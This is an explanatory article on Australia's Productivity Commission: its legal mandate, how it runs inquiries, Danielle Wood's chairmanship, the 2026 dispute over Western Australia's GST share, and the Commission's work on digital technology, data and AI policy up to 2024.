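# Australia's Productivity Commission: mandate, leadership and its path into AI policy

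## What the Commission may do, and how a public inquiry works

The Productivity Commission is the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. It belongs to the Treasury portfolio, the group of agencies that answer to the Treasurer, and is separate from the similarly named commissions of several states. It investigates questions, takes evidence largely in public, and publishes findings and recommendations. It cannot make rules, apply them or penalise companies for breaking them.

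The Commission is also fairly small. Wikiwand's *Productivity Commission*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, lists 179 employees and an annual budget of A$41.7 million but gives no year, so the figures show only its rough size. In mid-2026 the Commission's *Our people and structure* page listed Danielle Wood as chair, Alex Robson as deputy chair, and nine other commissioners.

The Commission is separate from the Treasury, a government department whose officials advise the Treasurer, mostly in confidence, and carry out the Treasurer's decisions. The Commission has its own budget and permanent staff and works at arm's length from other agencies, according to its *How we operate*. When it runs an inquiry, it consults the Treasury, as well as banks and unions. It is not a regulator like the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which can enforce company law against a firm. A parliamentary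 committee also holds inquiries and takes submissions, but its members are elected politicians and it reports to its own House.

The Productivity Commission can recommend changes but has no power to enact them. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of one of its inquiries, recommended making digital financial reports compulsory for listed companies and other public interest entities. Parliament would have to amend the Corporations Act 2001 for that to happen, the Treasury would set the timetable, and ASIC would specify the file format.

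### From tariffs to productivity

*Australia's Productivity Commission* (2017) traces the Commission from the Tariff Board, which dates from the 1920s and advised on import duties, through the Industries Assistance Commission of the 1970s and 1980s to the Industry Commission of the 1990s. The remit widened from tariffs to government help for industry of any kind, and then to the performance of the whole economy.

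The economist Judith Sloan (2015) names two politicians as especially important to the Commission's history. John Howard resisted attempts to cut its funding heavily in the late 1970s, and Paul Keating moved it from the industry portfolio to the Treasury portfolio. The move probably mattered a lot, because an industry minister hears mostly from the firms that want protection, while a treasurer has more reason to ask what protection costs everybody else.

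In April 1998 the Industry Commission merged with two smaller bodies, the Bureau of Industry Economics and the Economic Planning Advisory Commission, according to the lobbying firm Hawker Britton's *Agency Snapshot* (2013). The *Productivity Commission Act 1998* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1998) received assent on 16 April 1998. The Government needed votes in the Senate to pass the bill, and according to Sloan it accepted some "strange provisions" from the Australian Democrats, then a minor party, while the core of the bill survived.

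### What the Act permits

Parliament has amended the Act several times. The current compilation on the Federal Register of Legislation is No. 12, of 16 September 2026. The wording here comes from the June 2015 compilation, which has the same section numbers and headings.

Section 6 of the 2015 text on the Federal Register of Legislation lists the Commission's functions. The Commission holds inquiries into matters that the Minister (in practice the Treasurer) refers to it, and gives advice when the Minister asks. It does research on its own initiative and provides secretariat services to other government bodies. It also investigates complaints that a government business has an unfair advantage over private rivals, and must promote public understanding of its subject.

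That subject is "industry, industry development and productivity". The definition is broad, covering any federal or state law or administrative action that "affects or might affect" the productivity of the economy as a whole. Nearly all laws could do so, which is why a body that began with tariffs can write about privacy, copyright or artificial intelligence under its statute.

Section 8 lists ten needs that the Commission must consider. The first is to raise productivity to achieve higher living standards. The second is "to reduce regulation of industry", where this is consistent with the Government's social and economic goals. Others concern regional employment, ecological sustainability, international obligations and the hardship that economic change can cause. When the Commission favours fewer rules for a new technology, it is therefore partly following an instruction from Parliament.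 But the list also requires it to recognise the interests of employees, consumers and the community, so section 8 does not settle any particular case. The Minister can add further matters in writing.

A report on a referred matter must offer a variety of viewpoints and options. If the report relies on formal economic modelling, the Commission must use at least two models and disclose their assumptions. Where that is impracticable, it must appoint an independent panel and report the panel's views.

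The Governor-General, acting on the Government's advice, appoints the Chair and between four and eleven other commissioners. Commissioners serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed. At least one must know about environmental conservation, at least one about the social effects of economic adjustment, and at least one must have worked in Australian industry. The Governor-General may dismiss a commissioner for misbehaviour or incapacity, and must do so in certain cases, such as bankruptcy, 14 consecutive days' absence without reasonable excuse, or failure to disclose interests. Unwelcome advice is not a ground for dismissal, but a government that dislikes a commissioner's work can appoint somebody else when the term ends.

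### Who chooses the subject

The Productivity Commission's *Our core functions* page divides the Commission's work into streams, which differ in who chooses the topic and what happens to the result.

| Type of work | Who picks the subject | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | The Government, through terms of reference from the Treasurer | The Minister must table the report in Parliament |
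| Advice on request | The Government | The Minister may publish it, with deletions if necessary, or keep it private |
| Self-initiated research | The Commission | The Commission publishes it |
| Performance reporting | Largely fixed in advance, by statute or by agreement between governments | The Commission publishes regular series, such as the Report on Government Services |
| Competitive neutrality complaints | The person or business that complains | The Commission reports to the Minister |

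Ministers control whether anyone else sees the advice they request under section 17, but they give up that control when they refer a matter for inquiry. According to the Productivity Commission's *Inquiries, research and advice requested by government*, the Government chooses an inquiry when an issue is contentious or complex, or may affect some groups much more than others, and asks for research or advice on narrower matters.

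The Commission's performance reporting duties come from different sources. For the comparison of government services, the Commission acts as secretariat to a steering committee of federal and state governments, as the Productivity Commission's *Core functions* explains. The Act requires the annual report to cover assistance to industry and its effects. The Commission also used to investigate whether a surge of imports justified temporary "safeguard" protection. The Government decided in August 2025 to give that role to the Anti-Dumping Commission, and the Productivity Commission lost it on 29 September 2026, according to the Productivity Commission's *Safeguard action investigations*.

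In describing how it operates, the Productivity Commission says that "the Government largely determines our work program" but that the findings are its own. The Productivity Commission's *Corporate plan 2026-27* (2026) lists work that governments had commissioned for the year, including work on barriers to business dynamism, housing regulation and a second review of the National Agreement on Closing the Gap, which concerns outcomes for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The Government therefore influences the Commission mainly by choosing what it studies, although the Commission can also start its own research without permission.

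### What productivity measures

Two measures recur throughout the Commission's work. The first, labour productivity, is output per hour worked. For example, if a bakery makes 1,000 loaves with 100 hours of labour, its labour productivity is 10 loaves an hour. If it then installs more ovens, raising its capital stock by 20%, and makes 1,100 loaves in the same 100 hours, its labour productivity rises by 10%, to 11 loaves an hour.

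Much of that gain came from having more equipment. Multifactor productivity removes this effect by dividing output by a combined measure of labour and capital. Suppose labour makes up 60% of the bakery's costs, excluding flour and power, and capital makes up 40%. Combined input has then grown by 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 20% = 8%. Output has grown by 10%, so multifactor productivity has grown by 1.10 ÷ 1.08 − 1, or about 1.9%. If the bakery had instead reached 1,100 loaves by planning its batches better, with the old ovens and the same hours, both measures would have risen by 10%.

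Economists therefore use multifactor productivity to gauge gains from technology and better organisation. But it is a residual, so it also includes any errors in measuring output, labour or capital.

Headline estimates of productivity gains can vary considerably with the measure used. In its 2025 report, the Productivity Commission judged that AI would probably add more than 2.3% to multifactor productivity over a decade, and equated this to a gain of about 4.3% in labour productivity. Such gaps usually arise because better technology makes investment more worthwhile, so each worker also ends up with more capital.

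Recent Australian figures are weak for both labour and multifactor productivity. In the March quarter of 2026, output rose by 0.3% but hours worked rose by 0.9%, so labour productivity fell by 0.6%, according to the Productivity Commission's *Productivity update* (2026). In the June quarter, output and hours both grew by 0.4%, leaving labour productivity unchanged. It grew by only 3.6% in total over the twelve years from June 2014. Multifactor productivity fell by 0.5% in 2024–25, compared with average growth of 0.4% a year over two decades, according to Accounting Times' report on the Commission's annual bulletin, *Australia's multi-factor productivity fell in 2024–25, PC analysis finds* (2026).

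### One inquiry from start to finish

This slowdown was the stated reason for the data and digital technology inquiry. On 13 December 2024 the Commission received terms of reference from the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the Government's productivity agenda. The third was "Harnessing data and digital technology". The terms required public consultation, an interim report in mid-2025 and a final report within twelve months, with estimates of the benefits where possible.

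The terms did not mention artificial intelligence. The Commission itself chose to examine AI, copyright, access to data, privacy law and digital financial reporting. A reference sets the field and the deadline, but this one was loose enough to leave the commissioners a lot of freedom. Section 11 gives them a little more by letting them make recommendations on any relevant matter, whether or not the Minister asked. The Minister could have amended or withdrawn the reference at any time before he received the report.

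The terms also did not require hearings, so companies and agencies could decide for themselves what to hand over in the 2025 inquiry. Under the 2015 wording, the Chair can demand documents only where the Minister has required hearings or the inquiry concerns a competitive neutrality complaint. In those cases, a person who intentionally refuses risks up to six months in prison. Hearings also give the public another way to contribute. Before those planned for May 2026 in an inquiry on structural steel, the Productivity Commission's *Fabricated structural steel safeguards* page invited participants to expand on their submissions, respond to other people's and answer commissioners' questions, with transcripts to follow online.

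Two commissioners, Stephen King and Julie Abramson, ran the inquiry with a team of staff. The Act allows this by letting the Chair set up a Division of a few members that counts as the whole Commission for one task. King disclosed in the report that he was also leading a statutory review of the federal data-sharing law and worked part-time at Monash University.

The Productivity Commission began with an informal call for ideas, which anyone could submit until 15 January 2025, according to the inquiry's early web page. This stage helps the commissioners find out which problems people have before there are any proposals to defend. They also checked what other parts of government were already doing, such as expanding the Digital ID system. On 19 May they released a questionnaire on specific reforms, which drew 75 responses.

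The interim report, published on 5 August, contained draft recommendations. This is probably the most useful stage for participants, since they can object to a definite proposal while there is still time to change it. More than 700 of the inquiry's 774 submissions came after the interim report. The Commission also held 193 meetings with 138 organisations, and three roundtables. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services attended the copyright roundtable on 30 September, along with representatives of authors, publishers, record companies and unions.

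Submissions come only from those who choose to write, so counting them does not measure public opinion, but their arguments can influence the Commission's recommendations. In its interim report, the Commission asked whether compulsory digital reporting should extend beyond company financial reports, for instance to sustainability reports. XBRL International, which promotes the data format for such reporting, wanted sustainability reports included from the start. Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, among others, wanted them added later. The Commission recommended starting with financial reports alone, but drafting the law so that the Government could add other kinds later.

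Not every inquiry has a draft report, because the Minister decides whether to require one. The published timetable for *Business reporting requirements*, a 2026 inquiry, goes straight from a call for submissions to a final report due by February 2027.

King and Abramson sent the final report to the Treasurer on 10 December 2025, three days before the deadline. As the terms of reference required, it went beyond the draft by advising on how to carry out the reforms and what might go wrong. The Government then controlled when the report was published. Section 12 gives the Minister 25 sitting days to table a report in each House, which can take months because only days when that House meets count. In this case the wait was short, and the Government released all five reports on 19 December, with 47 recommendations in total, as The Adviser's *Productivity Commission suggests rightsizing the Consumer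 Data Right* reported.

The Government was then free to ignore all of them, because the 2015 text does not require it to adopt a recommendation, explain a refusal or reply. The report's advice that AI-specific rules should be a last resort changed nobody's legal obligations. But a government cannot lawfully rewrite the findings or keep an inquiry report from Parliament indefinitely, so anyone who wants to argue for the recommendations can use the report's evidence. In practice, governments accept many of the Commission's recommendations, according to Wikiwand. Wood wrote in the Commission's August 2026 corporate plan that governments had "taken steps to implement many of our recommendations" from the five inquiries. That is the Commission's own account of its influence, and "taken steps" can mean anything from passing a law to releasing a consultation paper.

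## Danielle Wood and the Commission's independence in practice

Danielle Wood has chaired the Commission since November 2023. She began her career there as a graduate, according to the Women in Economics Network, a professional group she co-founded. She later worked at the consultancy NERA and directed merger investigations at the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the competition regulator. She then moved to the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, where she ran the government budgets program and later the institute. She is the first woman to lead the Commission or any of its predecessors, according to Treasury's *Appointment of Productivity Commission Chair* (2023).

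Danielle Wood was not the Government's first choice as chair. On 24 July 2023 Chalmers (2023) announced that Cabinet had chosen Chris Barrett, a senior official in the Victorian treasury. Barrett had been chief of staff to an earlier Labor treasurer, Wayne Swan, when Chalmers was Swan's deputy chief of staff, according to The Conversation's *Chris Barrett becomes new head of the Productivity Commission*. Barrett withdrew in early September to take up another opportunity, and Chalmers announced Wood on 6 September. Chalmers (2023) said in *Press conference, Blue Room, Canberra* that the selection process, which included interviews with two departmental secretaries and the public service commissioner, had produced only two names, Barrett's and Wood's. On 28 September the Governor-General signed the instrument appointing Wood full-time Chair for five years from 13 November 2023.

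In opposition, Labor had criticised the political connections of Wood's predecessor, Michael Brennan, who had worked for senior Liberals. Barrett would have invited the same complaint about ties to Labor. Wood was harder to portray as partisan, because she had spent part of that year telling the Labor Government to make bolder decisions on tax and spending. When a journalist read some of her comments to Chalmers, he replied that he and Wood would not agree on everything, "and it wouldn't be much use if we did".

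### What the chair decides

The Chair decides which commissioners run each inquiry. Stephen King and Julie Abramson ran the inquiry into data and digital technology. According to Wikiwand, Abramson joined the Commission in December 2015 and King in July 2016, both while the Liberal-National Coalition was in office. So when Wood, a Labor appointee, presents the Commission's position on AI, she is mostly presenting work led by two commissioners whom the Coalition first appointed.

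The chair is also the Commission's main public voice, and her speeches and interviews range more widely than its reports. On AI in particular, it helps to know whether a view she expresses comes from a Commission report or only from her speeches and interviews.

### Wood's views on AI

Wood (2025) called AI a "general purpose technology" in *Growth mindset*, her address to the National Press Club on 18 August 2025. She meant that, like electricity or the internet, it could change how nearly every industry works. She said the Commission's estimated labour productivity gain of more than 4% over a decade would be worth A$116 billion in extra economic activity, and she opposed a new overarching regulatory framework. Both points came from the interim report that King and Abramson had released two weeks earlier.

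She spoke more freely in *What Transformative AI Could Mean for Australia*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker recorded after the 2026 federal budget and published by early June. She called the 4% figure conservative. The figure combines estimates of how much more efficiently people can do particular tasks with the number of tasks affected, and works out to about 0.4% a year. That would roughly double Australia's recent growth rate, but only because that rate is so low.

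Walker put the chance that AI will be at least as big as the Industrial Revolution at 20% to 40%, by which he meant productivity growth of perhaps three to five times its historical average. Wood declined to give a number but thought there was "a real chance" of it. She said AI would have to speed up innovation itself, since new ideas drive productivity in the long run. The Commission did not model that case, so its 4% figure applies to a world in which AI makes existing work cheaper but does little to speed up discovery.

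Wood considers diffusion "the main game" for Australia. Only 1% to 2% of Australian innovation is new to the world, she told Walker, and most of the rest is firms adopting what others have invented. About 60% of Australian businesses say they use AI, but often for something like drafting client emails. Early general-purpose technologies took decades to pay off because businesses had to reorganise around them. She expects AI to pay off faster, but still over "years to decades". By her account, the Commission's own use is fairly modest too, with AI helping staff to code, analyse data and summarise submissions.

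One remedy she suggested was modelled on the extension services that Australian governments have run for farmers for about a century. Extension staff show farmers new crop varieties or methods of pest control and take the farmers' problems back to researchers. A similar service might help small and medium businesses, which often lack the managers to redesign their work around AI. Later in June she told the Commonwealth Bank's chief economist that Australia was behind the United States, Britain and Canada in adopting AI, and that firms had to move beyond "shallow adoption", as reported in Cyber Daily's *Productivity Commission says the productivity slump can be cured by AI* (2026).

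Wood is sceptical of forecasts that count the tasks AI can do and infer mass unemployment. She cited estimates from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, that about 4% of jobs are at high risk of automation, while AI is likely to assist with another 31%. The effect on employment depends partly on how hard it is to separate a job's tasks. She said AI can read scans at least as well as a radiologist, yet the number of American radiologists has risen because someone still has to talk to patients and take responsibility for mistakes. Cheaper services can also attract enough new customers to keep employment up.

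Radiology is a well-protected profession with heavy legal liability, so it is probably a poor guide to jobs like data entry, which Wood expects to disappear. She also accepted Walker's point that some jobs could look safe until AI takes over the last human task. She seems more worried about the effect on young people, because junior staff acquire judgement by doing routine work, which is the easiest to automate.

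Asked whether AI might escape human control, Wood said governments should pay attention when credible people warn of extinction. But she did not think an Australian AI Act would help, because the danger would come from models built overseas and the law would mainly burden local businesses. She preferred the new AI Safety Institute and international agreements, which cost Australia so little that they are worthwhile even though nobody can estimate the risk well.

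This argument is reasonable for a catastrophe that starts abroad, but weaker for harm that foreign models do to people in Australia, where the Government can set conditions of sale, as it does for imported cars. Wood instead argues that existing laws cover most of those harms and that governments can fill the gaps. She conceded that this approach would have limits if AI's harms fell outside those laws.

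The Commission reached its 4% estimate and its preference for existing law through an inquiry. Wood's remarks on extension services, radiologists and extinction were personal opinions she gave in an interview.

### The fight over Western Australia's tax share

A chair who speaks her mind is some evidence of the Commission's independence, but independence can mean freedom to choose its subjects, freedom to reach its own findings, or being safe from reprisal when those findings are unwelcome. The Commission could easily have one of these without the others. A dispute about the goods and services tax (GST) tested all three in August 2026.

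The GST is a 10% tax on most purchases, which the federal government collects and shares among the states and territories. Before 2018 the shares were meant to let every state provide a similar standard of services, so a state with large mining royalties received less. Parliament changed this in 2018, and no state can now receive less per person than New South Wales or Victoria, whichever is in the stronger fiscal position. Only Western Australia, which has very large iron ore revenues, has gained from the rule, and the federal government makes extra payments so that the other states are no worse off.

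The Commission called these changes "a costly mistake" when it published its interim report on 14 August. *GST distribution reforms* (2026) puts their cost to taxpayers at almost A$23 billion by 2024–25, more than four times the projection. In that year, Western Australia received enough to meet 113% of its assessed needs, compared with 98% for the other states. Raising the other states to Western Australia's fiscal capacity would have taken about A$47 billion more that year. The Commission recommended moving back towards the old system, with targeted changes.

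The 2018 law required this review by the end of 2026, according to Treasury's *Productivity Commission Inquiry into 2018 changes to GST distribution* (2025), so neither the Commission nor, really, the Government chose the subject. Chalmers wrote broad terms of reference but asked the Commission to be "cognisant of the Commonwealth's policy commitments" on the GST. This was a fairly plain hint, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised to keep Western Australia's deal. The Government also tries to influence the Commission's wider agenda. Just before Wood took office, it issued the Commission's first Statement of Expectations, which she had agreed to in advance. Treasury's *Refocusing and renewing the Productivity Commission* (2023) lists the topics on which ministers wanted more work, including digital technology, climate change and population ageing.

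The Commission's freedom to choose its subjects is thus the weakest of the three. It showed much more independence in its findings, where it noted the Prime Minister's promise and recommended the opposite.

Albanese rejected the advice at once. *The Australian GST* (Rovinsky, 2026) quotes him as saying there would be "no change to WA GST arrangements whilst I'm prime minister". He added that anyone who asks the Commission for advice should expect "the sort of economic rationalist view of the world" (Grattan, 2026, *Pragmatism holds Albanese to bad GST carve up*). (Michelle Grattan is a political journalist with no connection to the Grattan Institute.) "Economic rationalist" is an Australian label, usually unfriendly, for people who trust markets over government intervention. Wood had already accepted some criticism of her profession, writing in *Economists have lost their power. Here's how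 to fix it* (Wood, 2024) that most economists had failed to foresee the global financial crisis.

Albanese also claimed that the Morrison government had commissioned the review. Grattan calls this misleading, because the 2018 law required the review and Albanese's own Treasurer issued its terms of reference.

He has an obvious motive. Grattan points out that Labor holds 11 of Western Australia's 16 federal seats. The state also has a lot to lose. The WA Government's campaign page, *GST Reforms WA*, puts the possible loss at around A$6 billion a year. The Nightly's *Albanese defies criticism of colleagues, premiers, treasurers and economists* reports that the state is due to receive A$9.3 billion in 2026–27, so the loss would be nearly two-thirds of that. The state's premier, Roger Cook, called the Commission "east coast clowns".

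Still, governments have a right to reject advice, and name-calling is a mild reprisal. Angela Jackson, a commissioner who co-wrote the report, defended it on television within a fortnight of its release. Public hearings began on 14 September as planned. The Queenslander's *GST revolt continues with treasurer's 'privilege' claim* (2026) reported that the New South Wales treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, used the hearings to attack Western Australia's "privileged place". The final report is due before 31 December 2026.

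Wood's term runs until November 2028. Since unwelcome advice is not a ground for dismissal, a government that wanted to punish the Commission would more likely trim its budget, send it fewer inquiries or let commissioners' terms lapse. Any of these could take years to show, and outsiders would struggle to prove the government's motive.

On 23 September, about a month after Albanese's remark, Wood took up the treatment of public institutions. In *Growing trust and trusting growth*, Wood (2026) argued that governments with little public trust find it harder to pass reforms, and that the resulting slower growth erodes trust further. She asked governments and pundits to be honest about trade-offs and to avoid denigrating institutions, in what sounds like a reply to Albanese.

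### Does the Commission pick its targets?

Richard Denniss, co-chief executive of the Australia Institute, a think tank, has called for the Commission's abolition. Yet in The Point on 31 August 2026 he called Albanese's attack unfair, because every economist he knows thinks the Western Australian deal was a waste of money. He instead accuses the Commission of being selective by staying silent about the deal in 2018, overlooking fossil fuel subsidies while urging cuts to spending on people in need, and being harder on Labor governments than on Liberal ones.

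He has a point about 2018, because an earlier Commission inquiry helped bring about the deal. Denniss quotes Mathias Cormann, a minister at the time, saying that the Government had built its plan "on the basis of that inquiry". A critic on a University of Adelaide blog complained that the Commission's draft report seemed designed to give Western Australia a greater share. By Denniss's account, the eventual deal went further and cost more than the Commission had recommended, so its 2026 findings need not contradict its earlier ones. But the Commission could have used its own research to warn about the cost as it grew. The review already scheduled for 2026 is a weak explanation for why it waited.

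Wood's record on fossil fuels is mixed. In her Press Club address she called a single national carbon price the cheapest way to cut emissions, a view the coal and gas industries are unlikely to welcome, and she wanted to close gaps in emissions policy for heavy vehicles and smaller industrial sites. However, Denniss's narrow claim holds, because Wood named no fossil fuel subsidy and the tax concession she singled out for winding back was one for electric cars.

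His broader claim that the Commission objects only to help for those with the least does not hold up. In the same speech, Wood proposed cutting company tax to 20% for firms with turnover below A$1 billion and taxing all businesses' cashflow at 5%, so the largest companies would have paid the new tax without getting the cut. She also wanted better teaching materials in every classroom, partly because more than half of the most disadvantaged 15-year-olds do not read proficiently.

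Peter Costello, who was the Liberal treasurer when Parliament created the Commission, alleges the opposite party bias to Denniss. After the Government's August 2025 economic roundtable, he said he had been told that the Commission avoids topics likely to anger the Labor Government, according to *Peter Costello slams 'politically correct' Productivity Commission*. His claim is hearsay, and Denniss offers little more than the 2018 episode to support his. The GST report shows that the Commission will contradict a Labor prime minister when the law requires it to examine the question. It is weaker evidence about what the Commission would choose to investigate unprompted, which is what both men are complaining about.

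## From digital technology to AI: the Commission's work up to 2024

The Commission studied how businesses use computers long before AI became a political subject. It wanted to know why a technology that anyone could buy raised productivity more in some firms and countries than in others. It later asked much the same question about AI, and some of its answers were nearly the same.

### Gains without a computer industry

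Australian firms bought computers quickly in the 1990s. Information technology rose from 8% of business investment in 1989–90 to 18% in 2000–01. The share of firms using computers grew from about half in 1993–94 to nearly 85% by 2000–01. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, invited the Commission to work out what the economy had gained.

The Productivity Commission's *ICT Use and Productivity* (2004) estimated how much information technology contributed to the acceleration in annual labour productivity growth in the late 1990s. Giving each worker more information technology equipment added 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to the acceleration. Computers also let firms reorganise and offer new products, which added another 0.1 to 0.2 points through multifactor productivity. The abstract puts the total at up to half a point. However, firms were also adding other kinds of capital more slowly,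 mostly for reasons unrelated to computers, and this offset some or perhaps all of the equipment effect.

Firms told the researchers that the benefits arrived six months to three years after installation. They had to retrain staff and change how they worked, and good managers made a large difference. Wood is applying this fairly old finding to AI when she urges companies to go beyond "shallow adoption".

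Australia achieved all this while making very little of the equipment. An earlier Productivity Commission paper has the heading "Australia is an advanced ICT user, not producer". In 2004 the Commission saw little case for more widespread government support, and thought governments should concentrate on competition, skills and flexible markets. This position is probably the best precedent for its later lack of enthusiasm for an Australian AI industry. But hardware prices were then falling by 10% to 20% a year in competitive markets. A country that imports its technology does less well if a few suppliers can raise their prices or refuse to sell.

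### The missing gains and the turn to data

By 2016, smartphones and online platforms had spread widely without any obvious rise in productivity. In his introduction to the Productivity Commission's *Digital disruption* (2016), the chairman, Peter Harris, offered three possible explanations: the gains might be late, government policy might be holding them back, or the technology might matter less than people thought. He did not choose between them. American research suggested that measurement errors were too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

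Harris was wary of forecasts, and recalled that the United States had tried delivering mail by cruise missile in 1959. But according to the ABC journalist Ryan (2016), the paper warned that digital disruption could threaten 40% of jobs within ten to 15 years, partly through machine learning. Ten years have passed, and the estimate Wood now cites is about a tenth as large.

Harris's introduction mentions AI only briefly, as a technology that might need rules to protect society's moral standards. He otherwise wanted governments to redesign regulation to "enable rather than block" new technology, without favouring any particular one. The Commission's later preference for technology-neutral regulation therefore predates its detailed work on AI.

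The Commission was already working on data, which AI developers would later need in large quantities. Reviews of the financial system in 2014 and competition policy in 2015 had led the Government to request an inquiry into data, according to *PC News* (2017). *Data availability and use* (2017), the inquiry's final report, went to the Government on 31 March 2017 and was published on 8 May. The Commission thought Australia's data rules were based on avoiding risk, and that small changes would not fix them. People cannot know what a dataset is good for until somebody has explored it, so officials who wait for a proven use may never release anything.

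It proposed a new law for sharing government data, with a National Data Custodian to oversee it. Consumers and small businesses would also get a "Comprehensive Right" to a machine-readable copy of their data, which they could send straight to another company. The draft report would also have let people tell companies to stop collecting data about them. ZDNet's *Productivity Commission calls for Data Sharing Act as consumer opt-out rights binned* reported that the Commission dropped this proposal after submissions argued it would need too many exceptions.

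The Government set up a taskforce to respond and promised to introduce open banking from 2018, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Parliament then created the Consumer Data Right in 2019. A borrower can now have her bank send her transaction history to an approved rival, which can use it to offer her a better loan. The Government applied the right to banking first, then chose energy as the next sector in 2020 and telecommunications in January 2022.

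The law on government data, the Data Availability and Transparency Act, did not pass until 2022. It lets federal agencies share data with approved users, but Parliament excluded businesses and charities, which the original bill would have included.

Uptake of the Consumer Data Right, the Commission's best-known data reform, was slow. By mid-December 2022 banking had 114 active data holders but only 38 companies approved to receive the data. Giving people a legal right to share data does not guarantee that companies will build anything worthwhile with it. In December 2025 the Commission recommended "rightsizing" the scheme to make it simpler and cheaper, as The Adviser reported.

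### Advancing Prosperity

The Commission returned to digital technology in a much larger inquiry. In February 2022 Josh Frydenberg, then the Coalition's treasurer, asked it for the second of its five-yearly reviews of Australia's productivity, which cover the whole economy instead of one industry or law. Labor won office that May, so Chalmers received the report, *Advancing Prosperity*. The Commission finished it in February 2023, nine months before Wood became chair.

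The Productivity Commission's *5-year Productivity Inquiry* (2023) has nine volumes. The first is an overview and the others set out the evidence, including a modelling appendix. Volume 4, "Australia's data and digital dividend", covers data and digital technology, and an interim version of it came out in August 2022.

The volume explains how digital tools can lower the cost of finding things, copying them, moving them, keeping track of them and checking who somebody is. A bank that builds software to assess loans, for example, can use it for one more customer at almost no extra cost. Many firms can also use the same data without using it up. But if the law forces a company to share everything it collects, the company has less reason to collect it. The Commission wanted consumers to be able to move the data that they and a business create together, but not the analysis that the business adds.

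Most of its evidence on adoption came from a 2019–20 survey by the Australian Bureau of Statistics. About 57% of businesses used cloud computing, 6% used data analytics and even fewer used AI. AI use exceeded 10% in knowledge services, such as finance and professional work, and in media and telecommunications. The Commission ran regressions on the survey data to separate the effects of size, industry and location. Larger firms were more likely to use almost every technology, while being outside a city made little difference except for two kinds of business software.

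These figures are now only of historical interest. They predate ChatGPT, and even then they probably missed some AI, because firms may not have noticed it in software they bought. The comparison with other countries is perhaps more informative. Australia ranked third in the OECD for business use of cloud computing but trailed in AI and data analytics. One study ranked it eighth in the world for AI in 2020, but the Commission pointed out that the ranking partly reflected academic publications, which do not necessarily lead businesses to use more AI.

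When asked what limited their use of technology, businesses most often named slow internet, a lack of skills, and uncertainty about costs and benefits. Slow internet affected 28% of farming, forestry and fishing businesses, against 16% in retail, the next-highest industry. Medium and large firms cited cost more often, probably because they had older systems to replace. But across all businesses, fewer than one in seven named the most common barrier. Many firms may not have seen a use for the more advanced tools, and faster internet would do little to change that.

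The Commission's proposals dealt mainly with things that governments fund or control.

| Area | Problem | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Regional internet | Governments chose sites and technologies without explaining why | Publish the reasons, evaluate past projects, and move to competitive tenders once enough companies would bid |
| Digital identity | The federal system worked only for certain federal services | Open it to state services and to companies such as banks |
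| Government data | The 2022 Act shut out businesses and charities | Let approved private bodies use the data, first for research and later commercially |
| Health records | Only 10% of specialists had used My Health Record, the national store of patient information | Require practitioners to upload relevant information unless the patient has opted out |
| Skills | Businesses in all industries increasingly needed technical skills | Use short courses and industry certificates, and match migration rules to employers' needs |
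| Cyber security | Firms spend too little because others bear part of the cost of a breach | Let businesses report incidents through a single channel |
| Government agencies | Their digital policies overlapped or conflicted | Coordinate agencies and involve industry more |

The Commission could be cautious about its own ideas, as it was with its tender proposal. Companies would compete to provide a minimum standard of internet service in a region, using whatever technology they liked, and the lowest bidder would win. The Government had tried something similar for telephones in 2001, and no company took part. NBN Co, the state-owned broadband company, warned that bidders might pick the most profitable areas and leave the rest. The Commission still thought tenders would be more efficient, but wanted a regulator to test the market first.

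### What the 2023 report had to say about AI

In Volume 4, the Commission treated AI as one of several promising technologies, alongside blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing. It defined AI as the ability of computers to simulate human intelligence and perform tasks such as recognising speech, moving objects and making strategic decisions. Its examples included banks automating decisions on loan limits and cities using sensors to detect when equipment needs maintenance. It expected automation to replace some tasks, make other workers more productive and create some work that needed new skills.

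AI features most prominently in the discussion of ethics. The Commission described ethical use, "particularly via artificial intelligence", as an emerging subject that mattered because people would avoid technology they did not trust. It found broad agreement on ethical principles but thought they were hard to put into practice, and wanted more information before deciding whether government had a role. It said any regulation, including privacy law, should target high-risk areas and avoid unduly limiting productivity.

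The Commission therefore already favoured narrow, risk-based rules and wider access to data in February 2023. Understandably, it did not yet have a method for deciding when AI needed a new law, since ChatGPT had come out only about ten weeks before it finished the report.

Later in 2023 the Government organised its productivity agenda into five pillars: a dynamic and resilient economy, a skilled workforce, data and digital technology, better care services, and cheaper, cleaner energy. These closely followed the five themes of *Advancing Prosperity*. Digital technology had been the subject of one volume of a very wide inquiry, and was now one of five areas in which the Government had promised to act. This is why it later received its own inquiry.

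### Where Australia might gain from AI

Early in 2024, a few months into Wood's term, the Commission published *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, a series of three research papers. The series covers AI uptake and the role of government, regulation, and data policy. Stephen King, who co-led the 2025 inquiry, was the commissioner responsible.

The Commission thought Australia's short-term opportunities lay in adapting general-purpose models to local needs and using them, often through software that firms already had. It also saw some room for Australian developers to train models on smaller, high-quality datasets. It thought governments should provide skills and digital infrastructure, build public trust and set a good example in their own use of AI. None of this requires an Australian competitor to the large American developers, and sponsoring one would put public money where the Commission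 saw less to gain.

Businesses adopting AI would also have to invest in changing their management, training and processes, and this would probably take many times more spending than buying the technology, according to Startup Daily's *The Productivity Commission wants a light touch on AI regulation* (2024). This repeats the 2004 argument about desktop computers.

The paper on data policy took up issues left unresolved in 2017 and added text and data mining, which includes copying large amounts of material to train AI models. The Commission wanted clear and consistent arrangements for such mining. Four months later it told the Senate that these arrangements "could be a major boost" to Australian AI development, and that Australia could learn from copyright rules overseas while protecting the incentives of creative industries. When the 2025 inquiry returned to the question, authors and record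 companies disputed that Australia could do both.

### A test for new laws

The regulation paper contains most of what was new in 2024. In it, the Productivity Commission asked governments to start with how people use AI, or are about to, and then check whether that use makes serious harm more likely than it would otherwise be. It said the comparison should be with real life, so a self-driving car, for instance, should be compared with a competent human driver rather than a world without road deaths. Governments should then work out who can control the risk, which might be the developer, the business that adapts the model or the person using it.

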